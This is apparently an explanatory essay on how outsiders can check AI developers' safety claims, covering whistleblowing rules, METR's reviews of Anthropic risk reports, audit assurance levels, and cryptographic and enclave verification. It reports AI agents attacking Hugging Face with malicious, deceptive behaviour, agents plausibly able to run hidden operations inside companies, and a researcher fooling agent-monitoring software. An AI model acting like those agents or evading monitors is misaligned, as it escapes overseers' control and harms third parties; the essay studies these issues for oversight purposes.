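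OpenAI has since changed its terms. In a 2025 survey of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it no longer used non-disparagement clauses except in specific cases where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. It said its confidentiality clauses could still restrict some public disclosures, but not reports to the company or regulators. According to the institute, Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024.

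Meta has openly enforced a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy. She wrote a critical book about the company, and Meta obtained an order stopping her from disparaging it. A British member of parliament said she faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily. Because the dispute is public, readers at least know not to treat her silence as agreement.

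### The right to warn

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It argued that, without effective government oversight, insiders are among the few people who can hold these companies to account. The letter asked companies to do four things:

- They should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding pay that staff have already earned.
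- They should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
- They should allow open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- They should not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists. The last request is the contentious one, because a company cannot recover a secret once someone has published it. Transformer describes executives' fear that staff could release trade secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing". But if the company alone decides whether its internal process has failed, it can keep a real danger hidden. An independent organisation with the power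 to declare that the process had failed would partly address both worries.

US law already protects some disclosures of trade secrets. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with staff and contractors. If they later sue someone they did not notify, they lose the right to some damages and legal fees.

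An engineer could therefore give a state official the full design of Lab A's harness to show that the company had broken the law. She could not use this immunity to give the design to a newspaper or to report a half-truth that no law forbids. The second limit matters less in California, which bans large developers from making misleading safety statements.

California's SB 53 also protects staff who report breaches of that law or specific, substantial dangers to public health or safety. According to Transformer, the law defines employees more narrowly than an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. European law goes further and sometimes protects disclosure to the media. The conditions include an authority's failure to act in time and an imminent danger to the public, according to the summary in OpenAI's staff policy (2026).

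Letting staff report false statements to officials in confidence does little to show that an uncontradicted statement is true, because the public hears of an objection only if an official acts on it. It may still deter a company from making a false claim.

### What developers' reporting policies cover

An employee may know that a statement is misleading even though the model is safe. Suppose Lab A's model is bad at hacking, but the report hides how poor the test was. The employee has no dangerous model to report, and perhaps no broken law. She may not know whether the company's reporting policy protects her unless it covers misleading statements.

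The Future of Life Institute surveyed developers on whether their policies explicitly covered misleading communications about AI capabilities, or gaps between public claims and internal practice. The table combines their answers with what they have published.

| Developer | What outsiders can read | Whether it covers misleading public statements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A general policy, revised in January 2026 | Not by name, and OpenAI did not select this option in the survey |
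| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety framework, updated in March 2026 | Yes, according to Anthropic, though the published policy has a narrower scope |
| Google DeepMind | A code of conduct, but not all of its internal policies | Yes, according to Google DeepMind |
| xAI | No full policy as of December 2025 | Only breaches of law, according to xAI |
| Meta and Mistral | No full policy as of December 2025 | Unknown |

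OpenAI's policy gives examples of safety concerns, including models that produce misleading outputs and failure to follow the company's safety framework, but does not mention misleading statements by the company. Staff can report misconduct that the policy does not list, so an engineer could still use it to report a misleading statement. She could also go to a public authority without telling OpenAI first.

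The policy treats leaks to the media as misconduct. In the survey, OpenAI had answered that it "broadly" protected disclosure to outside parties, which in the question included journalists, but in its accompanying note it referred only to government agencies. When it announced the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) also said that revealing trade secrets remained prohibited, apart from legally protected disclosures.

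Anthropic's survey answer is hard to check. The whistleblowing policy it published in December 2025 covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework. It leaves other wrongdoing to policies that were not public, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). A misleading risk report might count as a breach, because under the 2026 version of the framework these reports are meant to be "direct, candid, and informative".

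That framework also comes closest to ensuring that enough staff know the facts. Anthropic says it will share unredacted risk reports with a large number of employees, who can raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. But they raise those concerns internally, the company's leaders or governing bodies judge whether the redactions are significant, and readers may never learn that anyone objected.

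Internal reporting can still prevent harm by letting a company correct an error early, but it also carries risks for the people who report. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. These figures don't measure how much more dangerous internal reporting is, partly because employers can only retaliate against people they know about.

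Companies could make these channels more useful to readers by publishing how many reports they received and what happened next. AIWI found that none of the major developers did this regularly, although Anthropic had informally given some information to METR, an outside evaluator. Lab A could publish, for example, "Two employees reported that a public statement was misleading, and we corrected one statement."

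The OpenAI signatory who stressed informal pressure also described a more direct method, which they credited to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A company would mark certain statements as "underlined", and employees could anonymously attach caveats or contradictions that the public would see beside them. If anonymity raised each insider's chance of speaking from 10% to 30% in the original example, and nobody objected to a statement, the chance that it was false would fall to about 1%. Someone would need to remove trade secrets from the comments and confirm that they came from staff. If Lab A did this itself, it could delete an inconvenient caveat.

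### A draft honesty policy

A company could bring these rules together in a written policy on when it promises to be honest. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, is a detailed example that an AI developer could adopt to make some of its statements to AI systems believable. Developers often give AI systems false scenarios to test them, so a system that receives a sincere offer from its developer has little reason to believe it.

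In the draft, the developer promises not to lie to an AI system or otherwise intentionally deceive it, but only in statements between two special markers called honesty tags. Only designated staff may use the tags, and they should do so rarely. Forethought adds that the absence of tags should not normally count as significant evidence of deception.

There are two exceptions. The large body of text a model first trains on may contain false statements between the tags, so that the model can learn from realistic discussions of them. The developer may also use false tagged statements to test models that must withstand any input, if it cannot filter the tags out. The developer must train such models not to rely on the tags.

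Outside the tags, the developer still promises not to make deceptive offers of cooperation to a model that does not know about the policy, with a similar exception for testing.

The draft also binds the developer more firmly to some commitments than to others. The developer promises not to lie between the tags, will take "reasonable steps" against some kinds of misuse, and "intends" to compensate AI systems for any harm they suffer by helping it. Forethought varied the strength of these commitments because a company may regret a promise that is too strict, while staff may treat a weak one as permission to do anything it does not forbid. It recommends that a real policy state how firmly each part binds the company and how the company can change that part, though the draft leaves both unfinished.

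A version for Lab A's statements to the public might read:

> We will not publish a safety claim we believe is false, or leave out a fact that we know a careful reader would need to understand it. We may withhold trade secrets, and we will mark each place where we do. We will take reasonable steps to have the staff who ran a test check our wording. We intend to publish more about our methods as they lose commercial value. Staff may say publicly that a statement breaks this policy, as long as they do not describe a trade secret. We will announce any weakening of this policy six months before it takes effect.

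The exceptions in Forethought's draft have no good equivalent here, because Lab A does not need to test the public with false safety claims. Limiting honesty to marked passages would be a mistake, since readers would reasonably ask what the company allowed itself to say elsewhere. Marks could still show which claims had passed extra checks, as long as the ban on deception covered unmarked claims too. The promise to publish more about methods is the weakest, because Lab A can always say that a method still has commercial value.

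Forethought's draft forbids retaliation against staff who report breaches, and requires the company to log every known use of the tags. A compliance officer checks the log and publishes a report each quarter. Lab A could appoint someone to check its safety claims in the same way. But an officer on its payroll might own the same shares as the ten engineers and have the same reasons to stay silent.

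## Outside reviewers who see the confidential evidence

A reviewer from outside Lab A would have no salary or shares to lose by contradicting it. The reviewer could see the harness and full test logs in confidence, then say publicly whether the sentence about the cyber test was accurate.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has published several reviews of this kind. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the procedure in detail.

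### How METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report

Anthropic's report was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low, but not negligible, for its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. The review went as follows:

1. On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team its draft, the redactions it planned and the text that would replace them. METR could therefore compare the full version with the one the public would read.
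2. Anthropic shared other internal material, including sample data from earlier tests and a review of the draft by one of its own teams. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.
3. METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a list of factual assumptions on which the review would depend.
4. METR sought interviews with staff to find out whether the answers were accurate.
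5. METR asked for more detail on five subjects. One was whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it.
6. METR sent comments, Anthropic revised its report, and METR revised its review to cover the version of 26 October.
7. Anthropic read the review before publication to look for confidential information. It changed nothing, and METR published on 28 October.

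METR agreed that the risk was low, though it disputed some of the reasoning.

### What an assurance checklist adds

In its checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm or decline to confirm each assumption, with a brief explanation. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. Another was that METR's access was good enough to match the best performance Anthropic had seen internally. A third was that Anthropic had not held back any other information that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be.

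The assumption about essential information resembles Milgrom's statement "I have reported everything I know". The checklist makes the developer commit to it but does not verify it. If Lab A leaves a failed test out of its public report, it can argue that it never claimed to have described every test. It loses that defence once it has told a reviewer in writing that there were no other tests.

A checklist for Lab A's cyber test could cover the main things that readers of its sentence cannot see.

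| What readers cannot see | What a reviewer could ask Lab A to confirm |
|---|---|
| Which build Lab A tested | "The tested build is the released one, except that we switched off its refusals." |
| How hard the testers tried | "We know of no tool, prompt or setting that produces a higher score." |
| When Lab A set the threshold | "We set the threshold before the first test and have not changed it." |
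| Whether other tests went worse | "We have shown the reviewer every cyber test we ran on this model, including unfinished ones." |

METR published its questions but not Anthropic's answers, and did not state which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. The substance of one answer did become public. Anthropic had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Such pressure can teach a model to make its reasoning look harmless, which makes the reasoning weaker evidence of what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information on the subject.

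Nothing in METR's account suggests that the first answer was dishonest. A specific question led Anthropic to discover that it had been too confident. A reviewer who only checked the draft for consistency could easily have missed that overconfidence.

The interviews were a weaker check. METR wanted to speak to employees who had not seen the company's answers, because those who had seen them could repeat them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist.

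One interview can easily miss a problem. If one in five of the relevant employees knows that an answer is wrong and would say so in an interview, interviewing one employee at random would miss the error 80% of the time, while interviewing ten would miss it about 11% of the time. Volunteers are not a random sample, so the real odds could be better or worse. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the completed checklist, which would give many more people a chance to notice a false answer.

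Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the risk report and that it had received no reports of sabotage-related breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR had only the company's word for this, and the answer does not count employees who had concerns but did not report them. It is still more useful than no answer, because an employee who had made such a report would know that the answer was false.

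### METR's four criteria for redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions as well as its argument. METR assessed them on four criteria:

- *Scope*: what kinds of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
- *Justification*: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- *Balance*: whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
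- *Materiality*: whether any redaction mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The redactions were relatively small and covered technical details of how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how the models differed across generations, and the progress of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this so readers could be confident the rest of the text was unaffected. METR agreed that all the removed information was either commercially sensitive or open to misuse. It found the redactions justified on balance, because publishing the details would plausibly have helped competitors and would have done little for transparency or safety.

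Only two of the removed items were material to METR's assessment. One was an estimate of how much more *effective compute*, a measure that combines the amount of computation with improvements in training methods, Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than its earlier models. The other was details of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1, which Anthropic relied on to rule out dramatic differences in capability between the models. METR thought it was appropriate to withhold the information itself, but recommended that Anthropic summarise it. The final report told readers that METR had received the estimate and some of the details.

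Readers depend most on a reviewer when a redaction is material. Here METR could not directly verify the compute estimates, so it had to trust Anthropic's figures, and readers had to trust METR's judgement that the redaction was reasonable. A reviewer can confirm that a removed passage matches its label without being able to confirm that the passage is true.

METR could have settled the question about Lab A's eleven missing words without revealing anything useful to a rival. For example, it could have written, "The removed words describe the harness, as Lab A states, and do not change our view of the result."

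An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original objections, but some on the final list were new, so the totals do not show exactly how many it resolved. The number of objections could also fall because a reviewer gave in to pressure. Readers can tell which happened only if they can see the objections the reviewer removed.

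### The review of the Opus 4.6 report

METR made this easier in its next review, which covered Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) listed the objections METR had removed after Anthropic revised its report: two significant issues, six minor ones, and one that private correspondence had already largely resolved. METR also prepared its initial review as a separate document.

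The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, each with a footnote. Anthropic labelled four of them "intellectual property protection". METR found these labels appropriate overall, but noted that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was better described as commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to public safety, and METR would have added "operational security" to the label.

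These are small corrections, but "intellectual property" suggests that the company owns an invention or a method, whereas "commercially sensitive" could describe any fact whose disclosure would hurt its business. Readers may accept secrecy about a method more easily than secrecy about a disappointing sales forecast. Only someone who had read the passage could tell them which kind of fact Anthropic had removed.

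METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would do Anthropic some harm without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. However, it thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little harm to itself. METR did not say which passage, so readers cannot press Anthropic about it.

A review of redactions covers only material that was in the original report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions privately, and METR did not assess whether the facts in each answer should have been in the report. A developer could therefore score well on all four criteria by keeping awkward facts out of its internal draft and mentioning them only when asked. METR partly addressed this by stating in its review where private information had changed its mind. In one case it dropped an objection after Anthropic explained why the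 model had become more willing to help with safety research, but readers don't learn what the explanation was.

Reviewers can also point out misleading summaries of public evidence. Anthropic had written that none of 16 staff surveyed believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. According to Anthropic's system card, three had originally called this likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers when the company followed up. METR thought Anthropic's wording somewhat overstated the result and that the follow-up might have put pressure on the five. In the terms used for Lab A, Anthropic's statement comes close to a half-truth, because it gives the final count accurately but leaves out how Anthropic arrived at it. The original answers were public, so readers could have found the omission, but few would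 have compared the two documents.

Anthropic kept more control over this review than over the first. It could redact sensitive information and also had a general right to veto publication. It did not use the veto, and METR changed only the wording of one minor issue, to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR hopes to limit such rights to redaction in future. For this review, it had permission to say publicly that the work was under way, so if Anthropic had blocked publication, readers would have known that a finished review was missing.

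### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence

METR (2026) separated these two judgements most sharply in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research in any field was very low. METR agreed, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. Later evidence persuaded METR, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

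METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It expected Anthropic to update the report, and published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the changes. It recommended that readers use the original, which assessed the report as METR received it.

A headline such as "outside reviewer agrees that risk is very low" would have been accurate but misleading about this review. If Lab A's reviewer decided that the model was bad at hacking but that Lab A's test had been too weak to show it, Lab A could tell a half-truth by quoting only the first judgement. A reviewer can guard against this by putting both judgements in one sentence and reserving the right to correct the developer in public.

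### The Frontier Risk Report

In all three of these reviews, Anthropic wrote the argument and METR responded to it. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR wrote its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies used them internally. It examined whether AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could operate inside these companies without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small operation of this kind, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

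METR agreed the terms with each company in advance. Its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), describes advising on those negotiations. METR then gave each company a private report on that company's models. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR used in public.

Combining four companies in one report protects their secrets, because a conclusion about the group need not reveal which company a fact came from. However, readers cannot tell from that conclusion whether a particular company was the most careful of the four or the least. The right to approve evidence also allows a company to make the public case look stronger than the private one by releasing only favourable facts. METR can reduce this risk by basing its conclusions on all the evidence, including what it cannot publish, but readers then have to take more of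 the reasoning on trust.

Developers also worry about sharing a reviewer, because METR's staff now know things about four rivals that those rivals do not know about each other. Brundage and colleagues mention this concern and suggest using a *clean team*, a practice from company mergers in which a group of people may see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. They also suggest having auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. In the 2025 review, METR at first kept Anthropic's material within a small team and later got permission to discuss it with the rest of its core staff.

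### Four levels of assurance

The term "outside review" can describe both a three-week review and a three-year one. The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would make the difference clear. The table applies them to a favourable verdict on Lab A.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What readers could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months; the ability to query several versions of the model; written statements from the company | The auditor's own tests found no dangerous cyber skills, and Lab A's account had no glaring faults | Skills that need sophisticated elicitation, undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment |
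| 2. Moderate | Several months or more; internal safety documents, samples of logs, and interviews across several teams | Lab A ran the test as described on the model it released, and did not cherry-pick results in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | Lab A is very unlikely to be hiding a material result or a major unreleased model | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
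| 4. Very high | Continuous access for several independent teams; inspections at short notice; checks on the computing hardware | Lab A is not deceiving the auditors, even if it has tried hard to | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

The step from the first level to the second is the important one for detecting half-truths. At the first level, the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value, so a developer that describes its easy test and omits its hard one may pass. At the second, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence to draw conclusions and looks for selective reporting.

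METR's 2025 review had features of both. METR read unredacted internal documents, as an auditor would at the second level. But it relied on Anthropic's statements for several important facts and interviewed only one employee, so a cautious reader would treat its assurance as limited.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the top two. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, which could benefit if auditing became standard. The level descriptions are still useful because they include what an auditor could miss at each level.

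Even an accurate audit can mislead readers about the company as a whole. The auditor might examine Lab A's best-known model while Lab A uses a more dangerous one internally, or Lab A might change the audited model's settings the following week. The proposed remedy for the first problem is to audit companies instead of single products. For the second, auditors would specify the model version and settings each finding covers, and the finding would lapse if these changed materially.

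### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises when a large group of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) promises that the two will publish their findings and the terms and scope of their engagement.

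Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice after the first data proved too limited. The company let them talk to staff and gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' raw written reasoning. The researchers took no payment.

OpenAI asked the researchers to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Relevant events had happened before and after that week. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three researchers, wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement also excluded the extent of the break-in, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

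OpenAI published a separate 37-page report on the same day as the researchers' 91-page one. The researchers had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and confirming its claims was outside their remit. Their report is therefore a second account of part of the incident, not a verification of OpenAI's. It relies on records that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI drew on the researchers' findings when writing its own report.

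Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong raised further objections, several of them based on details in the full report. The researchers could not run the internal model responsible for most of the activity, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. One reader suspected that OpenAI was protecting research secrets, though nobody offered evidence of this. The researchers also had little time, so they relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and that model had played a small part in the attack. The researchers themselves reported that, in one case, the model's summary failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

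One critic argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse access next time. The concern about future access is fair, since METR needs the cooperation of the companies it examines. The concern about redaction is weaker. According to a statement at the top of METR's text, reposted by beSpacific as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. This statement applies the materiality criterion, but it cannot show what the researchers would have found if OpenAI had let them ask other questions.

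### When the developer sets the terms

Lab A could abuse outside review without lying to anyone. It could choose a lenient reviewer, show the reviewer only selected evidence, or rule out awkward questions. It could also supply the argument for the reviewer to comment on, so that nobody looked for problems outside it.

An organisation that chooses its own reviewers can make an undeserved clean verdict much more likely. Suppose that Lab A's cyber test has a serious flaw and that any reviewer has a 30% chance of missing it. If Lab A hires one reviewer and publishes the result whatever it is, the chance of an undeserved clean verdict is 30%. If it secretly hires three who work independently and publishes only the most favourable review, the chance rises to about 66%. Announcing the reviewer's name before work starts, and promising to publish the result, would prevent this.

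Payment can also influence a reviewer. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but developers give it access to models and let it use them for free. Readers of the Hugging Face report noted an estimate that the investigation used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing services at public prices. Free use is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee because METR cannot spend it on salaries, but an evaluator without access to the leading models could do much less of its work.

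Brundage and colleagues want auditors' fees never to depend on the findings, and ultimately want audited companies not to pay their auditors directly. They also propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. Some of these rules may be hard to apply at first, because few people have the necessary expertise and many of them hold shares in AI companies.

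Publishing the terms of a review lets readers allow for the developer's control over it, although that control remains. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) discloses that OpenAI limited which recommendations it would consider about how it had tested an open model. They had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be possible within 14 working days using data that OpenAI could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations, and readers know that the terms excluded any requiring more time, such as a six-month study.

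METR's evaluation of GPT-5 carried a similar warning. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text, a condition that METR said applied to no other report on its website at the time. Approval by communications staff is more worrying than a security check, because their job is to protect the company's image. Sato, a METR staff member, later listed what METR had redacted, including the wording of the assurance checklist, and said none of it had affected the conclusions.

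Brundage and colleagues think that auditors, like financial auditors, should draw an adverse inference when a developer withholds evidence without a good reason. For example, if Lab A refused to show its second cyber test, the reviewer could write, "Lab A did not let us see this test and gave no adequate reason, so we do not accept its claim." The reviewer would be applying the sceptical reasoning behind unravelling, while knowing which evidence is missing.

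### Reviewers who work inside the company

A reviewer who sees only the documents a developer sends over may never learn what else to ask for. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for an extended period, with access to its internal systems. METR tried a short version of this at Anthropic in early 2026. One of its researchers spent several weeks testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents and, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR said Anthropic would have caught the attempts almost immediately if it had also been monitoring the researcher's notes. METR could not have learned this from a description of the software alone.

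Embedding an evaluator in a company does more to address the objection about selected evidence than the one about independence. Someone who works beside a company's engineers for months may come to share their assumptions, and the company can still end the arrangement. An embedded evaluator who cannot publish is in much the same position as an employee under a broad confidentiality agreement and, like that employee, would need to be free to call a company claim misleading. The contract could also require the company to announce and explain it if the arrangement ends early.

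According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This is broader access than the researchers had at OpenAI, where they could not run the main model and their agreement did not cover the origins of the agents' behaviour.

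### What a legal duty would have to cover

METR's reviews have depended on the developers' consent. Platformer described the outside access to the Hugging Face records as voluntary, and noted that OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail. A company that expects a bad review can decline to have one, and readers may not be sceptical enough when a review is missing. A promise to hire outside auditors does not solve this if nobody can enforce it.

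A law requiring audits would stop Lab A from declining one. But if Lab A could still choose the auditor, limit the audit to one model and keep the report private, it could obey the law without making its public statement any easier to check. To help readers, the law would need to set a minimum level of assurance, give auditors a right to the evidence, and require a public summary with marked redactions. A regulator could receive the full version. A register of approved auditors would help readers check whether a reviewer was qualified, but not whether a particular audit had been thorough.

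Auditors also need oversight. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of publicly traded companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, with power to inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for health and defence. This requirement would affect only developers that want government contracts, but it could start sooner than a general law and would give auditors practice.

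Even an auditor with full legal powers would depend on records that the developer's own machines produce. An auditor reading Lab A's logs cannot tell from the text alone whether someone deleted the failed test before the audit. At the highest assurance level, auditors would also require records that reveal tampering, and would check the hardware that produced them.

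## Proving a claim without revealing the data behind it

Cryptography can help with deleted records because it can show whether someone has altered a file since a given date. In some cases it also lets outsiders confirm a test result without seeing the model or the questions. The table compares three techniques that Lab A could use.

| Technique | What Lab A could prove | Who could check it | Cost | What the checker has to trust |
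|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic commitment | A document has not changed since a certain date | Anyone to whom Lab A later shows the document | Almost nothing | The hash function and the date of publication |
| Secure enclave | A particular test, run on a particular model, gave this score | Anyone who can read a public log | About 48 times the price of ordinary testing in one prototype | The chip's maker, and whoever approved the test program |
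| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular model gave these answers or this score | Anyone who has the proof | Over 1,500 times the computing time of the model itself in one measurement | The mathematics and the software that checks it |

### Committing to a report before release

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different code, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a code. Lab A could use one as follows:

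1. It finishes its test report in March and attaches a long random number.
2. It computes the hash of the report and the number together.
3. Before the release on 6 April, it publishes the hash in a place it cannot later alter, such as a public log that someone else keeps.
4. In October, it publishes the report and the random number. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare the two codes.

The published code is a *cryptographic commitment*, which fixes the report's content without revealing it. Without the random number, a rival could guess the content of a simple report. For example, if the report said only "the model solved N of the forty exercises", the rival could hash all 41 possible versions and see which one matched the published code.

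The commitment proves that the report's text is unchanged, but it does not prove that the text is true, because a fabricated report can be hashed too. It does prevent Lab A from rewriting its March report to look more cautious if a hospital suffers an attack in June. Lab A could also commit to its threshold on 10 February and later prove that it chose the number before seeing the score.

Lab A could cheat by committing to two reports, with scores of eleven and twenty-five, and opening only the one that suited it. A public register that accepts one report per model would prevent this. Lab A could also refuse to open the commitment, so it should announce the opening date in advance.

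### Revealing only some passages

A *hash tree* lets Lab A reveal one passage of the report at a time, whereas with a single hash it has to reveal the whole report or none of it.

Suppose the report has eight passages. Lab A attaches a separate random number to each passage and hashes the two together, which gives eight codes. It then joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four codes, and repeats this step to get two codes and then one. It publishes only this last code, called the root.

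To reveal the third passage, Lab A publishes that passage, its random number and the codes for passage 4, for passages 1 and 2 together, and for passages 5 to 8 together. A reader hashes the third passage with its random number, combines the result with each of the three codes in turn, and checks that the final code equals the root, all without seeing the other passages. A report with 1,000 passages would need only ten codes for each passage revealed.

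Lab A's reviewer can compute the root from the full report and print it in the public review. Readers can then confirm that every passage Lab A publishes appears word for word in the document the reviewer saw. If Lab A also publishes either the text or the code for every passage, readers can tell when one has been removed.

The eleven words that Lab A removed as a trade secret could form their own passage. Once the harness is obsolete, Lab A could reveal them, and readers could check whether they described a harness. A company that has promised to do this risks being caught if it labels a bad result a trade secret. But Lab A builds the tree, so the tree would not show whether Lab A had left a test out of the report beforehand.

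Hash trees can also hold a record of a model's calculations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that commits to all the intermediate values of one calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. A zero-knowledge system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a full calculation by Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters (internal numbers set by training). The faster method checks much less, and it also reveals the parameters along the path.

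### Running the test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave can show that Lab A ran the test, which a commitment cannot do. It also helps when Lab A and the reviewer each hold something they do not want to share. Lab A does not want to hand over its *weights*, the parameters that make up most of the model, because anyone who has them can run a copy, and the reviewer wants to keep the exercises private because Lab A could train the model on them.

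Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a protocol in which neither side has to give way:

1. The reviewer and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. A fresh enclave starts. The chip signs a record of the software inside it, using a key that nobody can extract. This signed record is an *attestation*.
3. Lab A and the reviewer each check the attestation against published software. Lab A then encrypts its model, and the reviewer encrypts the test, so that only this enclave can read them.
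4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.
6. Users can later send prompts to a model in another enclave, which stops if the model's hash does not match the log. Each reply comes with an attestation that links it to the tested model.

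The log could then show that a model with a certain hash had solved eleven of forty exercises, without Lab A seeing the exercises or the reviewer receiving the weights.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors instead of the graphics processors (GPUs) that usually run AI models. To make the model fit, the researchers compressed each parameter to four bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests and compared its results with the uncompressed model's results on a GPU. Speed and price are per *token*, a word or part of a word.

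| Measure | Compressed model in the enclave | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to a reference text | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

At these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor without an enclave, and adding the enclave roughly doubles that cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times on GPUs with enclave features, but when they wrote, those features could not protect a model spread over several GPUs, as the largest models are.

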